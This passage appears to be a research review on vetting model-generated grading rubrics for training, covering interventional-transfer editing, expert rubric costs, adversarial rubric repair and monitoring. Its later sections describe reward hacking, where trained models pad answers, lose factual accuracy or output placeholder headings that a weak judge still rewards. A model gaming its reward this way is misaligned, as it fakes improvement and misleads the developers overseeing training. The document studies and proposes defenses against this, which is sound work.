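Some differences between human and generated rubrics are matters of judgement. In one *RubricBench* task, a user asks what 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate rather than guess. The generated rubric accepts an assumed rate and checks the calculation. Asking is safer, but some users would prefer an estimate that clearly states the assumed rate.

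An expert rubric is therefore a useful standard but not a final one. When it differs from a generated rubric, an expert who wrote neither should check the disputed criteria against the source. This would correct errors like the Tesla figure and let the project add valid criteria that the first expert missed.

### What expert rubrics cost

The time a rubric takes varies widely. HealthBench has about 9.7 criteria per conversation. If a physician needed five minutes to write and check each one, a rubric would take about 50 minutes, and the whole benchmark more than 4,000 hours. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 research tasks, took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task, though this includes work other than writing the criteria.

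At those rates, experts would need about 42 hours to write reference rubrics for 50 short medical conversations, and up to 1,400 hours for 50 long research reports. They can therefore write reference rubrics for a sample of tasks, but rarely for a whole training set. The agent that Gerek and colleagues used wrote a rubric for about 25 cents.

### How many expert rubrics a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how small a difference the project needs to detect. On the 50 BigFinanceBench questions, the 95% interval for the share of expert criteria that FinAutoRubric covered with the right value was 51.8% to 69.9%, or about 9 points either way. Such an interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks. The next table applies that rule to the intervals Lee and colleagues report.

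| Tasks with expert rubrics | Coverage | Kendall's tau | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±13 points | ±0.13 | ±6 points |
| 50 | ±9 points | ±0.09 | ±4 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±0.07 | ±3 points |
| 200 | ±5 points | ±0.05 | ±2 points |

Fifty tasks are enough to find a serious problem, such as a rubric generator that misses half of the experts' criteria or shifts scores by 18 points, but barely enough to choose between two good generators. On BigFinanceBench, FinAutoRubric's tau was 0.094 higher than its closest competitor's, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.001 to 0.190. New tasks would help more than extra responses to the same 50, because errors cluster within a task.

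### Using the result on tasks without an expert rubric

A comparison on a sample tests the whole method of writing rubrics, including the author model, its prompt and its source material. A good result supports using that method on similar tasks, but it doesn't show that any particular new rubric is sound. Even if the average recall is 80%, a new rubric may omit the most important requirement.

Results can also vary widely between tasks that look similar. FinAutoRubric covered 80.8% of expert criteria with the right value on one finance benchmark and 40.7% on another. In *RubricBench*, one method using its own rubrics reached 25.3% on safety tasks and 74.2% on instruction following. A project should therefore sample the tasks it will use and stratify the sample as it would for an expert review.

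Published expert rubrics are convenient, but the author model may have seen them. Lee and colleagues blocked access to the sites that host the benchmarks and searched the activity logs for signs that the models had found the answers. Those precautions can't remove anything a model learned in training. Newly written rubrics for private tasks give a fairer test, provided the experts finish them before seeing the generated ones. The project would also have to repeat the comparison after changing the author model or its prompt. It could reuse the same expert rubrics as long as neither the model nor its developers had used them to improve the method.

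## Editing responses to see whether two rubrics move together

Matching criteria measures how far two rubrics overlap in meaning, and comparing scores measures how far they agree on the responses at hand. Neither shows how the expert score changes when a response is improved until it satisfies the generated rubric, as training is meant to do. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, test this by editing a response to suit one rubric and counting how many verdicts on the other rubric's criteria change as a result. This method leaves both rubrics unchanged, whereas Qi and colleagues damaged rubrics.

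### How the method works

The method, called interventional transfer, has four steps.

1. A response model answers a question, and an author model writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. A judge applies the generated rubric and the expert rubric to the response.
3. The response model edits its own answer, changing as little as possible, so that it satisfies every criterion of one rubric (the target) or none of them.
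4. The judge applies the other rubric to the edited response.

Suppose this other rubric has n criteria, and the response satisfies m of them before the edit and m′ after it. For an edit that makes the response pass the target rubric,

gain = (m′ − m) / (n − m)

For an edit that makes it fail the target rubric,

loss = (m − m′) / m

Each formula divides the net change by the number of criteria that could have changed in that direction. A criterion the edit accidentally breaks cancels one it satisfies, so a gain can be zero or negative even if some criteria improved. To combine results across questions, the researchers add the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

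In the lease example, the edits can target either the six generated criteria or the lawyer's four. In the next table, edits meant to pass the target criteria start from the bad summary, and edits meant to fail them start from the good summary.

| Edit | Criteria met on the other rubric, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated rubric | Lawyer's: 2 of 4, then 3 of 4 | Gain of 1/2 |
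| Fail the generated rubric | Lawyer's: 4 of 4, then 1 of 4 | Loss of 3/4 |
| Pass the lawyer's rubric | Generated: 5 of 6, then 5 of 6 | Gain of 0/1 |
| Fail the lawyer's rubric | Generated: 4 of 6, then 0 of 6 | Loss of 4/4 |

To pass the generated rubric, the bad summary must add the 60-day notice period and keep the false 30-day one, which C3 requires. The edited summary contradicts itself, but it satisfies E1 as worded, so it counts as a gain. It still leaves out the ban on pets.

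To pass the lawyer's rubric, the editor corrects the notice period and adds the ban on pets. The correction makes the summary meet C1 but fail C3, and no generated criterion covers pets. The summary is now accurate and complete, but its score on the generated rubric is still 5/6.

The last row assumes that the editor deletes the notice period and the deposit. If the editor instead changed them to 30 days and 500 euros, the summary would satisfy C3, and it would still satisfy C4 and C5, which don't specify the amount. The loss would be 1/4 instead of 4/4, so the result can depend heavily on how the editor makes a response worse.

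### Four uses for a generated rubric

Each combination corresponds to a different use. Editing a response to pass the generated rubric and then scoring it with the expert rubric tests the generated rubric as a training target. If the expert score doesn't rise, a model could earn a perfect reward without improving by the experts' standard.

Editing responses to fail the generated rubric tests whether that rubric can detect a decline in quality, for example after a developer changes a chatbot's instructions. If the edited responses also score much lower on the expert rubric, a fall in the generated rubric's score probably reflects a real problem.

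In the other two combinations, the response is edited according to the experts' criteria. Editing it to pass the expert rubric tests whether the generated score rises for a better response, and editing it to fail tests whether the generated score falls for a worse one. Even if the generated score falls only when a response gets worse, the generated rubric could still do badly on the second test by missing many other declines.

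### The asymmetry on HealthBench

Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes, and left out the benchmark's hardest subset. The author models were Qwen3.8-27B (a small open model), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a larger open model), and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the responses in the main experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them by majority vote over three runs. All criteria counted equally, and a model reworded the experts' negative criteria so that satisfying one was always good.

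| Edit | Use it stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated rubric | Training target | Significant gain only with Claude Opus 5's rubrics, 11% |
| Fail the generated rubric | Alarm for decline | 55% to 70% of met expert criteria lost |
| Pass the expert rubric | Detector of good responses | Significant gain only with Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Fail the expert rubric | Detector of bad responses | 40% to 65% of met generated criteria lost |

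The two directions differ even more in percentage points. In the same study, GPT-5's responses met 67% of the expert criteria on average. From that starting point, gaining 11% of the unmet criteria adds about 4 points, while losing 55% to 70% of the met criteria removes 37 to 47.

Which model writes the best rubrics depends on how the rubrics are used. When used as training targets, Claude Opus 5's rubrics produced a gain 11 points larger than Qwen's (interval 4 to 17), but their lead over DeepSeek's could be due to chance. DeepSeek's rubrics were best at detecting bad responses, by about 10 points over each of the others. In the third row, the gain with Qwen's rubrics did not differ significantly from the results for the other two.

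Skalnes and colleagues suggest that rubrics overlap more on the criteria a response already satisfies than on those it fails. Generated criteria that the response initially satisfied averaged about 4.5 on a 0-to-9 scale of similarity to their closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those it failed. This makes sense for a strong response model, which usually covers the obvious points that any author would include, so the criteria it fails are more often particular to one author. Almost anyone would require a lease summary to state the deposit, but only the lawyer required it to mention the ban on pets, and only the author model required headings.

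### Editing for one criterion at a time

The researchers also made a separate edit to the original response for each criterion. When the edit satisfied a generated criterion that the response had initially failed, no expert criterion's result changed in 82% to 87% of cases. When the edit broke one that the response had initially satisfied, that figure was 47% to 57%.

The paper calls such criteria "irrelevant", but some may be valid requirements that the physicians left out, as with unmatched criteria. The figures still show a problem for training, because most of the additions the generated rubrics required did not raise the expert score.

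The single edits also measure redundancy within a rubric, which was highest in the expert rubrics. An edit that broke one expert criterion also broke at least one other in the same rubric 53% of the time, and an edit that satisfied an unmet criterion also satisfied another 29% of the time.

### Four earlier measures on the same rubrics

Before trying their own method, Skalnes and colleagues assessed the same three sets of rubrics with four existing measures, three of them from Dhole.

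- Matching F1, with a model rating the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9
- The correlation between generated and expert scores across responses from eight models to the same question
- The same correlation across physicians' answers to different questions
- How often a rubric prefers a physician's answer to a deliberately poor one

All the results fell between 0.3 and 0.75, so the rubrics look mediocre for every purpose. Few differences between author models were significant. Qwen's rubrics had a slightly lower F1 than the other two sets, and they were 13 points worse than Claude Opus 5's at preferring the physician's answer.

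None of the four measures showed the asymmetry, and they probably couldn't have. Matching doesn't involve responses, and a correlation combines rises and falls in one number. A correlation can also be almost perfect when passing the generated rubric would barely help, because good responses may satisfy both rubrics and bad ones neither, even though the remaining criteria in the two rubrics are unrelated.

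The results also depended on the matching prompt and the response models. F1 was about 0.5 with Dhole's prompt but fell to about 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. "Gives the deposit as 900 euros" implies "gives the deposit", but not the reverse, so even close criteria can fail this test in one direction. Readers can therefore learn little about a rubric from an F1 of 0.5 unless the evaluator also gives the matching prompt. The correlation changed with the choice of response models, though the order of the three authors stayed fairly stable.

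### Physicians' answers as known-good responses

The fourth measure treats physicians' answers as good. Qwen3-30B-A3B writes the poor answers, which have to satisfy an expert rubric for an unrelated question. Even the expert rubrics preferred the physician's answer only about 60% of the time, although the distinction looks easy. The remaining 40% includes ties.

One reason is that the answers meant to be poor are not very poor. With the unrelated rubric, Qwen3-30B-A3B satisfied 41% of the expert criteria, down from 58%. When Skalnes and colleagues did the same with GPT-5, its share fell only from 67% to 58%, since a capable model can follow irrelevant instructions and still answer the question.

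The physicians' answers also miss many of the criteria, and Dhole notes that they are not necessarily perfect by the expert rubrics. This may be partly because they are short. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers had 200 to 500. A short answer can be correct and useful to a patient but still miss many specific criteria.

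The 60% figure may therefore mean that the expert rubrics favour thoroughness more than a practising doctor would, so it does not show that physicians give bad advice. If a generated rubric often ranks a physician's answer second, an evaluator can't assume that the rubric is faulty, because the expert rubric may do the same. It would be safer to have clinicians compare each pair of answers without knowing who wrote them, and keep only the pairs with a clear winner.

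### How minimal the edits are

The model had instructions to edit as little as possible and keep the response close to its original length, but it did not manage this when it had to make the response fail a whole rubric.

| Edit | Words deleted or inserted, on average | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | 339 | 42% of the original |
| Fail the expert rubric | 277 | 62% of the original |
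| Pass the expert rubric | 118 | 123% of the original |
| Pass the generated rubric | 78 | 146% of the original |

A response that loses more than half of its text will fail many expert criteria, whichever rubric the editor was following. If the passages that satisfy those criteria were spread evenly through the response, deleting 58% of the text at random would remove about 58% of them, which is within the 55% to 70% that Skalnes and colleagues found. The estimate is crude because several passages may satisfy the same criterion and the edits also reword text, but it means that much of the apparent success as an alarm could come from the size of the cuts.

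Edits to fail a single criterion were much smaller, leaving 92% of the text, but they don't settle whether the two rubrics move together. If a response satisfied six expert criteria, each through its own passage, deleting a random 8% of the text would break at least one of them 39% of the time (1 − 0.92⁶). The edits for generated criteria broke at least one expert criterion in 43% to 53% of cases, which is not far above 39%.

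A control edit would show how much of the loss is specific to the rubric. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, so the first result was not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one of about the same size.

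Skalnes and colleagues cite this argument but report no such control. One control for their experiment would delete the same amount of text without regard to the target rubric. Another would paraphrase the response without changing its content, to see how often the generated score falls anyway. If the score falls after any edit, a drop is of little use as a warning.

This objection applies less to the weak result for training targets. Adding text might satisfy a few expert criteria by luck, but that would inflate the gains, and two of the three were still indistinguishable from zero.

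In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to cancel out the unintended changes a model makes when it edits a response. They studied reward models, which score responses for training, and had a model rewrite each response twice, first changing an attribute such as tone and then changing it back. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos while changing a text's tone, so comparing the original with the first rewrite would mix the effect of the tone with that of the typos. Comparing the two rewrites avoids this because neither has typos.

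The same procedure could delete the notice period from a lease summary, restore it, and compare the two edited versions, but the proof that it works assumes that edits have the same side effects in both directions. Here, edits that make a response fail a criterion shorten it, while edits that make it pass lengthen it, so rewriting twice might remove only part of the bias. Reber and colleagues also point out that adding a quality and removing it need not have equal effects. Some asymmetry could therefore remain even with perfect edits.

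### Who checks the edits and the verdicts

The algorithm assumes that an edited response either passes all the target criteria or fails all of them, and Skalnes and colleagues don't report how often this was true. If the editor left some generated criteria unmet, the gain on the expert rubric would be too low. Some rubrics may also be impossible to satisfy sensibly, like the lease rubric with its two notice periods.

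Qian and colleagues included this check when they edited responses to 1,500 tasks, half of them from HealthBench. After each edit, they rescored the response on the whole expert rubric and kept the edit only if the scores on the targeted criteria had changed and no others had. They revised failed edits and discarded those that revision didn't fix. For 1,498 of the tasks, they obtained an edit that changed the score on only one criterion.

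An editor given several attempts can therefore almost always break one expert criterion and leave the rest intact. This casts doubt on the 53% redundancy that Skalnes and colleagues found in expert rubrics, some of which may come from edits that cut too much rather than from overlapping criteria.

Even with clean edits, the judge has to recognise what changed. Qian and colleagues asked two judges which criteria each edited response violated. For single-criterion edits, one judge named exactly the right criterion 27% of the time and the other 34%. The test is strict, since one wrong verdict counts as a failure. With ten criteria, a judge that is right 90% of the time on each would pass only 35% of the time. But that judge would still make one wrong verdict per response on average, and a single-criterion edit is supposed to change only one verdict.

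Weak judges can fail to distinguish a response written to satisfy a criterion from one written to violate it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote pairs of such responses for HealthBench criteria. Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, although some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

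Gemini 3.8 Flash is a much stronger model, and voting over three runs removes some random errors, though not consistent ones. Skalnes and colleagues don't compare its verdicts with physicians'. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, gives some idea of the possible error from a different judge, GPT-4.1. That model reached an average F1 of 0.71 against physicians' verdicts on criteria that many HealthBench questions share. Repeating the experiment with a second judge, and having physicians grade some of the edited responses, would show whether the asymmetry depends on Gemini.

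### Where the pattern may not hold

Skalnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with other response models and found the same asymmetry in all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Because each model edits its own responses, the exceptions could reflect either the original responses or the way these models edit. Grok 4.20 also lost the largest share of the expert criteria it had satisfied, 37%, when it had to follow an unrelated rubric, so it may follow such instructions more thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 11%, so this wouldn't explain both exceptions. Having one model edit all the responses would separate the two explanations.

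All the questions are medical, and each rubric was written from the question alone. A rubric written from a reference answer or sample responses might transfer better. Finance would be a useful second test, because a criterion there often requires one exact figure, and an edit that supplies it should satisfy both rubrics. Equal weighting is another limit, since losing a warning about an emergency counts no more than losing a minor detail.

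Editing a response is also only a stand-in for training. The editor sees the whole rubric and satisfies it in one step with few changes, whereas a model in training never sees the criteria and finds, over many attempts, whatever changes raise its score. Some of those changes may improve its responses in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

The method needs an expert rubric for every question, so it is suited to testing an author model on a sample rather than vetting each new rubric. At 50 minutes per rubric, physicians would need about 88 hours to write 105 rubrics. The rest of the procedure, as published, needs no human work, but someone should at least read a sample of the edits to check whether the editor broke the intended criteria or just deleted half of the answer. Reading 50 pairs of original and edited responses at five minutes each would take about four hours.

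## Training models on vetted and unvetted rubrics

In the study by Skalnes and colleagues, a model edited its responses to satisfy generated rubrics. Even with the best of these rubrics, the edited responses met only 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. Training changes responses over hundreds of steps instead of one, so an omission from the rubric that affected none of the responses used for vetting can start to matter later.

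### How training finds an omission

Suppose the lease rubric has sound criteria for the notice period, the deposit and clear English, but still has none for the ban on pets. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If a response earns reward R, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

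advantage = (R − μ) / σ

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next table shows a group of four summaries. The last column gives their advantages after someone adds a criterion for the pet ban.

| Summary | Notice | Deposit | Clear English | Mentions pet ban | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the pet criterion |
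|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 1.00 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0.67 | −1 | −1.41 |

Without the pet criterion, training encourages A and B equally, so even a small benefit from leaving out the ban can lead the model to omit it. If the judge accepts 95% of the shorter summaries as clear English but only 90% of those that mention pets, leaving out the ban raises the average reward by about 0.02. That difference would hardly affect a grade, but training can reinforce it at every step. A summary that says pets are welcome would also earn full reward.

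The criterion for clear English adds the same amount to all four rewards, so it cancels out of the advantages. Keeping a criterion that every response satisfies therefore does not harm these updates, and the criterion will affect the advantages as soon as a response fails it.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Incomplete rubrics can misdirect training even with a good judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with model-written rubrics from RubricHub. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria.

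The panel then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether a claim is true or forbid something. A longer answer could therefore collect more points, while its extra errors had little effect on its score. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. No people compared the responses, but model judges' common bias towards long answers probably doesn't explain the result, because here they preferred the shorter ones.

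### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such exploits before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats five steps.

1. An attacker model writes a response that should earn full reward despite a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. A judge applies the rubric. The attack counts only if the response satisfies every criterion.
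3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks and repairs.
5. The judge scores the response again, and a reviewing model checks that the revision addresses the defect and keeps the other valid criteria. The revision stands only if the response loses reward and the reviewer approves.

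The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response earns full reward until the repair adds a check for the location error.

An attacker with the lease could write a summary that omits the pet ban, which would reveal the missing criterion. The attacker could also expose C3, which rewards a summary for contradicting itself. C6, on headings, would probably remain in the rubric. RubricArmor tests whether bad responses can earn full reward, but not whether good ones lose it, so only the reviewer's reading protects against criteria that are too strict.

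Writing the bad responses matters more than thinking about what they might contain. The next table gives the share of response pairs that a judge ranked correctly, averaged over nine sets.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First draft | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised after a model wrote responses that satisfied it, with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
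| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The average rubric for one benchmark, JudgeBench, grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly changed existing criteria. The benefit also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. On that benchmark, switching from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to GLM-5.1 improved accuracy more than repairing Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics did.

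### Training on the repaired rubrics

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user queries. The unvetted rubrics were the first drafts that RubricArmor repaired. The queries, judge, equal criterion weights and training settings were also the same, which makes this an unusually clean test of vetting.

| Model | BiGGen Bench, before training | First drafts | Repaired | HealthBench-Hard, before training | First drafts | Repaired |
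|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

Training on the repaired rubrics raised scores by 2.0 to 3.9 points, compared with less than a point for the first drafts. The HealthBench-Hard result is the more persuasive because the training queries were general conversations and the test uses physicians' criteria. RubricArmor also beat four other ways of generating rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons across three general benchmarks.

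The scores come without margins of error, however. GPT-4.1-mini judged responses during training and the related GPT-4.1 judged responses in the tests, so the trained models may have benefited from errors that both judges share.

One model filled every role in RubricArmor except the judge, so the attacker, the defect checker and the reviewer could all miss the same error. Revision stopped for more than half of the queries after three rounds in a row without a change. Some of those rubrics may have been sound, but others may have had faults the model couldn't detect.

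### Selecting, adding and pruning

*Rubricon* combines similar attacks with several other checks. An author model writes five drafts of a rubric, and the system keeps the one whose criteria, on average, best distinguish a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. It then fills gaps with criteria from the other drafts and any explicit requirements the rubric missed.

In one further step, a model writes a deliberately bad response and a separate reviewer lists its defects. In another, a model writes a response that satisfies the whole rubric and a reviewer lists what it still lacks. Finally, the system removes criteria with a discrimination below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

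The next table shows how closely scores from the rubric correlated with scores from expert rubrics after each step, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Step | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 |
| Best draft selected | 0.364 |
| Criteria added from other drafts | 0.362 |
| Explicit requirements added | 0.362 |
| Defects of bad responses added | 0.388 |
| Omissions from high-scoring responses added | 0.395 |
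| Misleading criteria removed | 0.408 |

Selecting a draft and filling gaps from the others contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement came from the generated responses and the pruning, which agrees with the RubricArmor results. A second round of additions and pruning produced the final figure of 0.428.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, once with these rubrics and once with RRD's. On 500 other questions, the first model scored 73.9% by the physicians' criteria and the second scored 70.8%, a difference of 3.2 points (interval 2.1 to 4.3). The interval covers variation between questions but not between training runs.

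Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and testing. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same responses, the scores fell to 57.1% and 53.6%. Changing the judge moved the scores about five times as much as changing the rubrics did. But the order stayed the same with Claude and with a third judge, so the lead is unlikely to come only from exploiting Gemini's errors.

Because RRD also filters its criteria, this experiment compares two vetting methods. No model was trained on the first drafts of the rubrics, so the experiment cannot show how much refinement helped. *Rubricon* recommends always having experts review and improve the generated rubrics, because the pipeline depends heavily on models' judgements. According to the paper, this should take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch, which is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the time saved.

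### What expert answers add

Experts can also help by supplying a reference answer before the author model starts writing. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and evaluating it on 1,000 others. o3-mini wrote the generated rubrics.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% |
| One overall rating, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
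| Generated rubric, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Generating rubrics with reference answers raised the trained model's score by 3.9 points. When six models wrote rubrics without the answers, training on those rubrics led to scores from 31.1% to 34.2%, all below the score from the rubrics o3-mini wrote with the answers. The generated rubrics' lead of 1.1 points over the physicians' is too small to mean much, since another run with o3-mini's rubrics and reference answers scored 37.2%.

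An expert's good answer may save much of the work of writing criteria, but the model writing the criteria can copy too much from it. *Rubricon* had a model look for flaws by comparing responses with an expert's answer, and the model turned that expert's particular choices into requirements.

Reference answers also didn't solve the problem of anticipating mistakes. Removing the criteria that describe pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to predict which errors will matter. This may be why writing bad responses helps.

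### A bad rubric or a weak judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how far a weak judge can mislead training. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same responses to HealthBench-Hard questions.

Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to the science questions reached the length limit.

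Both judges applied the same criteria to the same responses, so the gap between their scores comes from the judges, not the rubric. The falling score from Claude shows that the responses got worse by the test's criteria, unless Claude's grading errors changed as training went on. It doesn't show that the training rubrics caused the decline.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two causes better, because its runs used the same rubrics with different judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose throughout training and reached 31.6%. A better judge can therefore prevent much of the decline without changing the criteria.

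Yang, Guo and colleagues reduced the damage by dropping a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single shortcut always earned a reward. Dropping about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This makes training more robust but does not fix flawed criteria. The false C3 and each sound criterion would still count half the time, so C3's relative influence would stay the same on average, and the pet ban would never count.

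Weights can also distort a comparison. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking each criterion's importance, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. This 1.6-point gain is about as large as the 1.2 to 1.5 points that RubricHub gained from pooling criteria, and within the 0.4 to 2.1 points that RRD gained from splitting and filtering. *Rubricon* and RRD use different weighting schemes, so some of the difference between their trained models may come from the weights.

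The choice of training questions matters too. Rubrics that help a model trained and tested on HealthBench may not help it elsewhere.

### When the test has the same gap

Testing a trained model on expert rubrics is better than relying on its training reward, but expert rubrics can share the weaknesses of generated ones. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score kept rising, yet the panel preferred the original model when judging without rubrics. Physicians' criteria, like generated ones, mostly reward answers for including things, which accounts for 76.1% of their weight. A model that learns to include more can therefore score higher on both sets of rubrics while its answers get worse overall.

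A more independent test is to have specialists compare responses from before and after training without seeing either rubric or knowing which model wrote which response. At five minutes per pair, 100 pairs would take one specialist about eight hours. The margin of error would be up to 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a 78% preference.

### Re-checking criteria during training

Some developers revise rubrics as the model learns. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe one method that derives new criteria by comparing the model's current responses with reference responses, and another that trains a rubric writer alongside the model. Both methods can respond to exploits that nobody predicted, but only after the model has started using them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that changing the rubric can reduce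 such exploitation but doesn't directly detect it. It offers a testbed for research on detection that gives the judge known biases and shows how training exploits them.

Each criterion added during training needs vetting like the original ones. It also changes what the reward measures, so a rise in reward after the addition no longer shows that the model has improved. A project therefore needs a separate test that stays the same throughout training.

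Automatic monitoring can help decide when to stop training. For example, a stronger judge can grade a sample at intervals. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this with a judge that cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

Another check needs no outside judge. The developer has the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same responses without it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' rubric score peaked. But because the gap follows the rubric score, it would not reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

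To find what a rubric omits, a specialist has to read responses without looking at the rubric. Full-reward responses are the most useful to read, because any serious defect in them is one that the criteria don't cover or the judge missed. Reading 50 at each of six points in training would take 25 hours at five minutes per response. If 5% of full-reward responses had a serious defect, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 40%.

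If a defect comes from the rubric and not the judge, the developer can repair the rubric and resume training from a version of the model saved before the defect appeared.

Reading a sample of responses works best for catching habits that recur across many tasks, such as padding or invented details. It would probably miss an omission in the rubric for one lease, because 50 responses cover few of the thousands of tasks in a training set.
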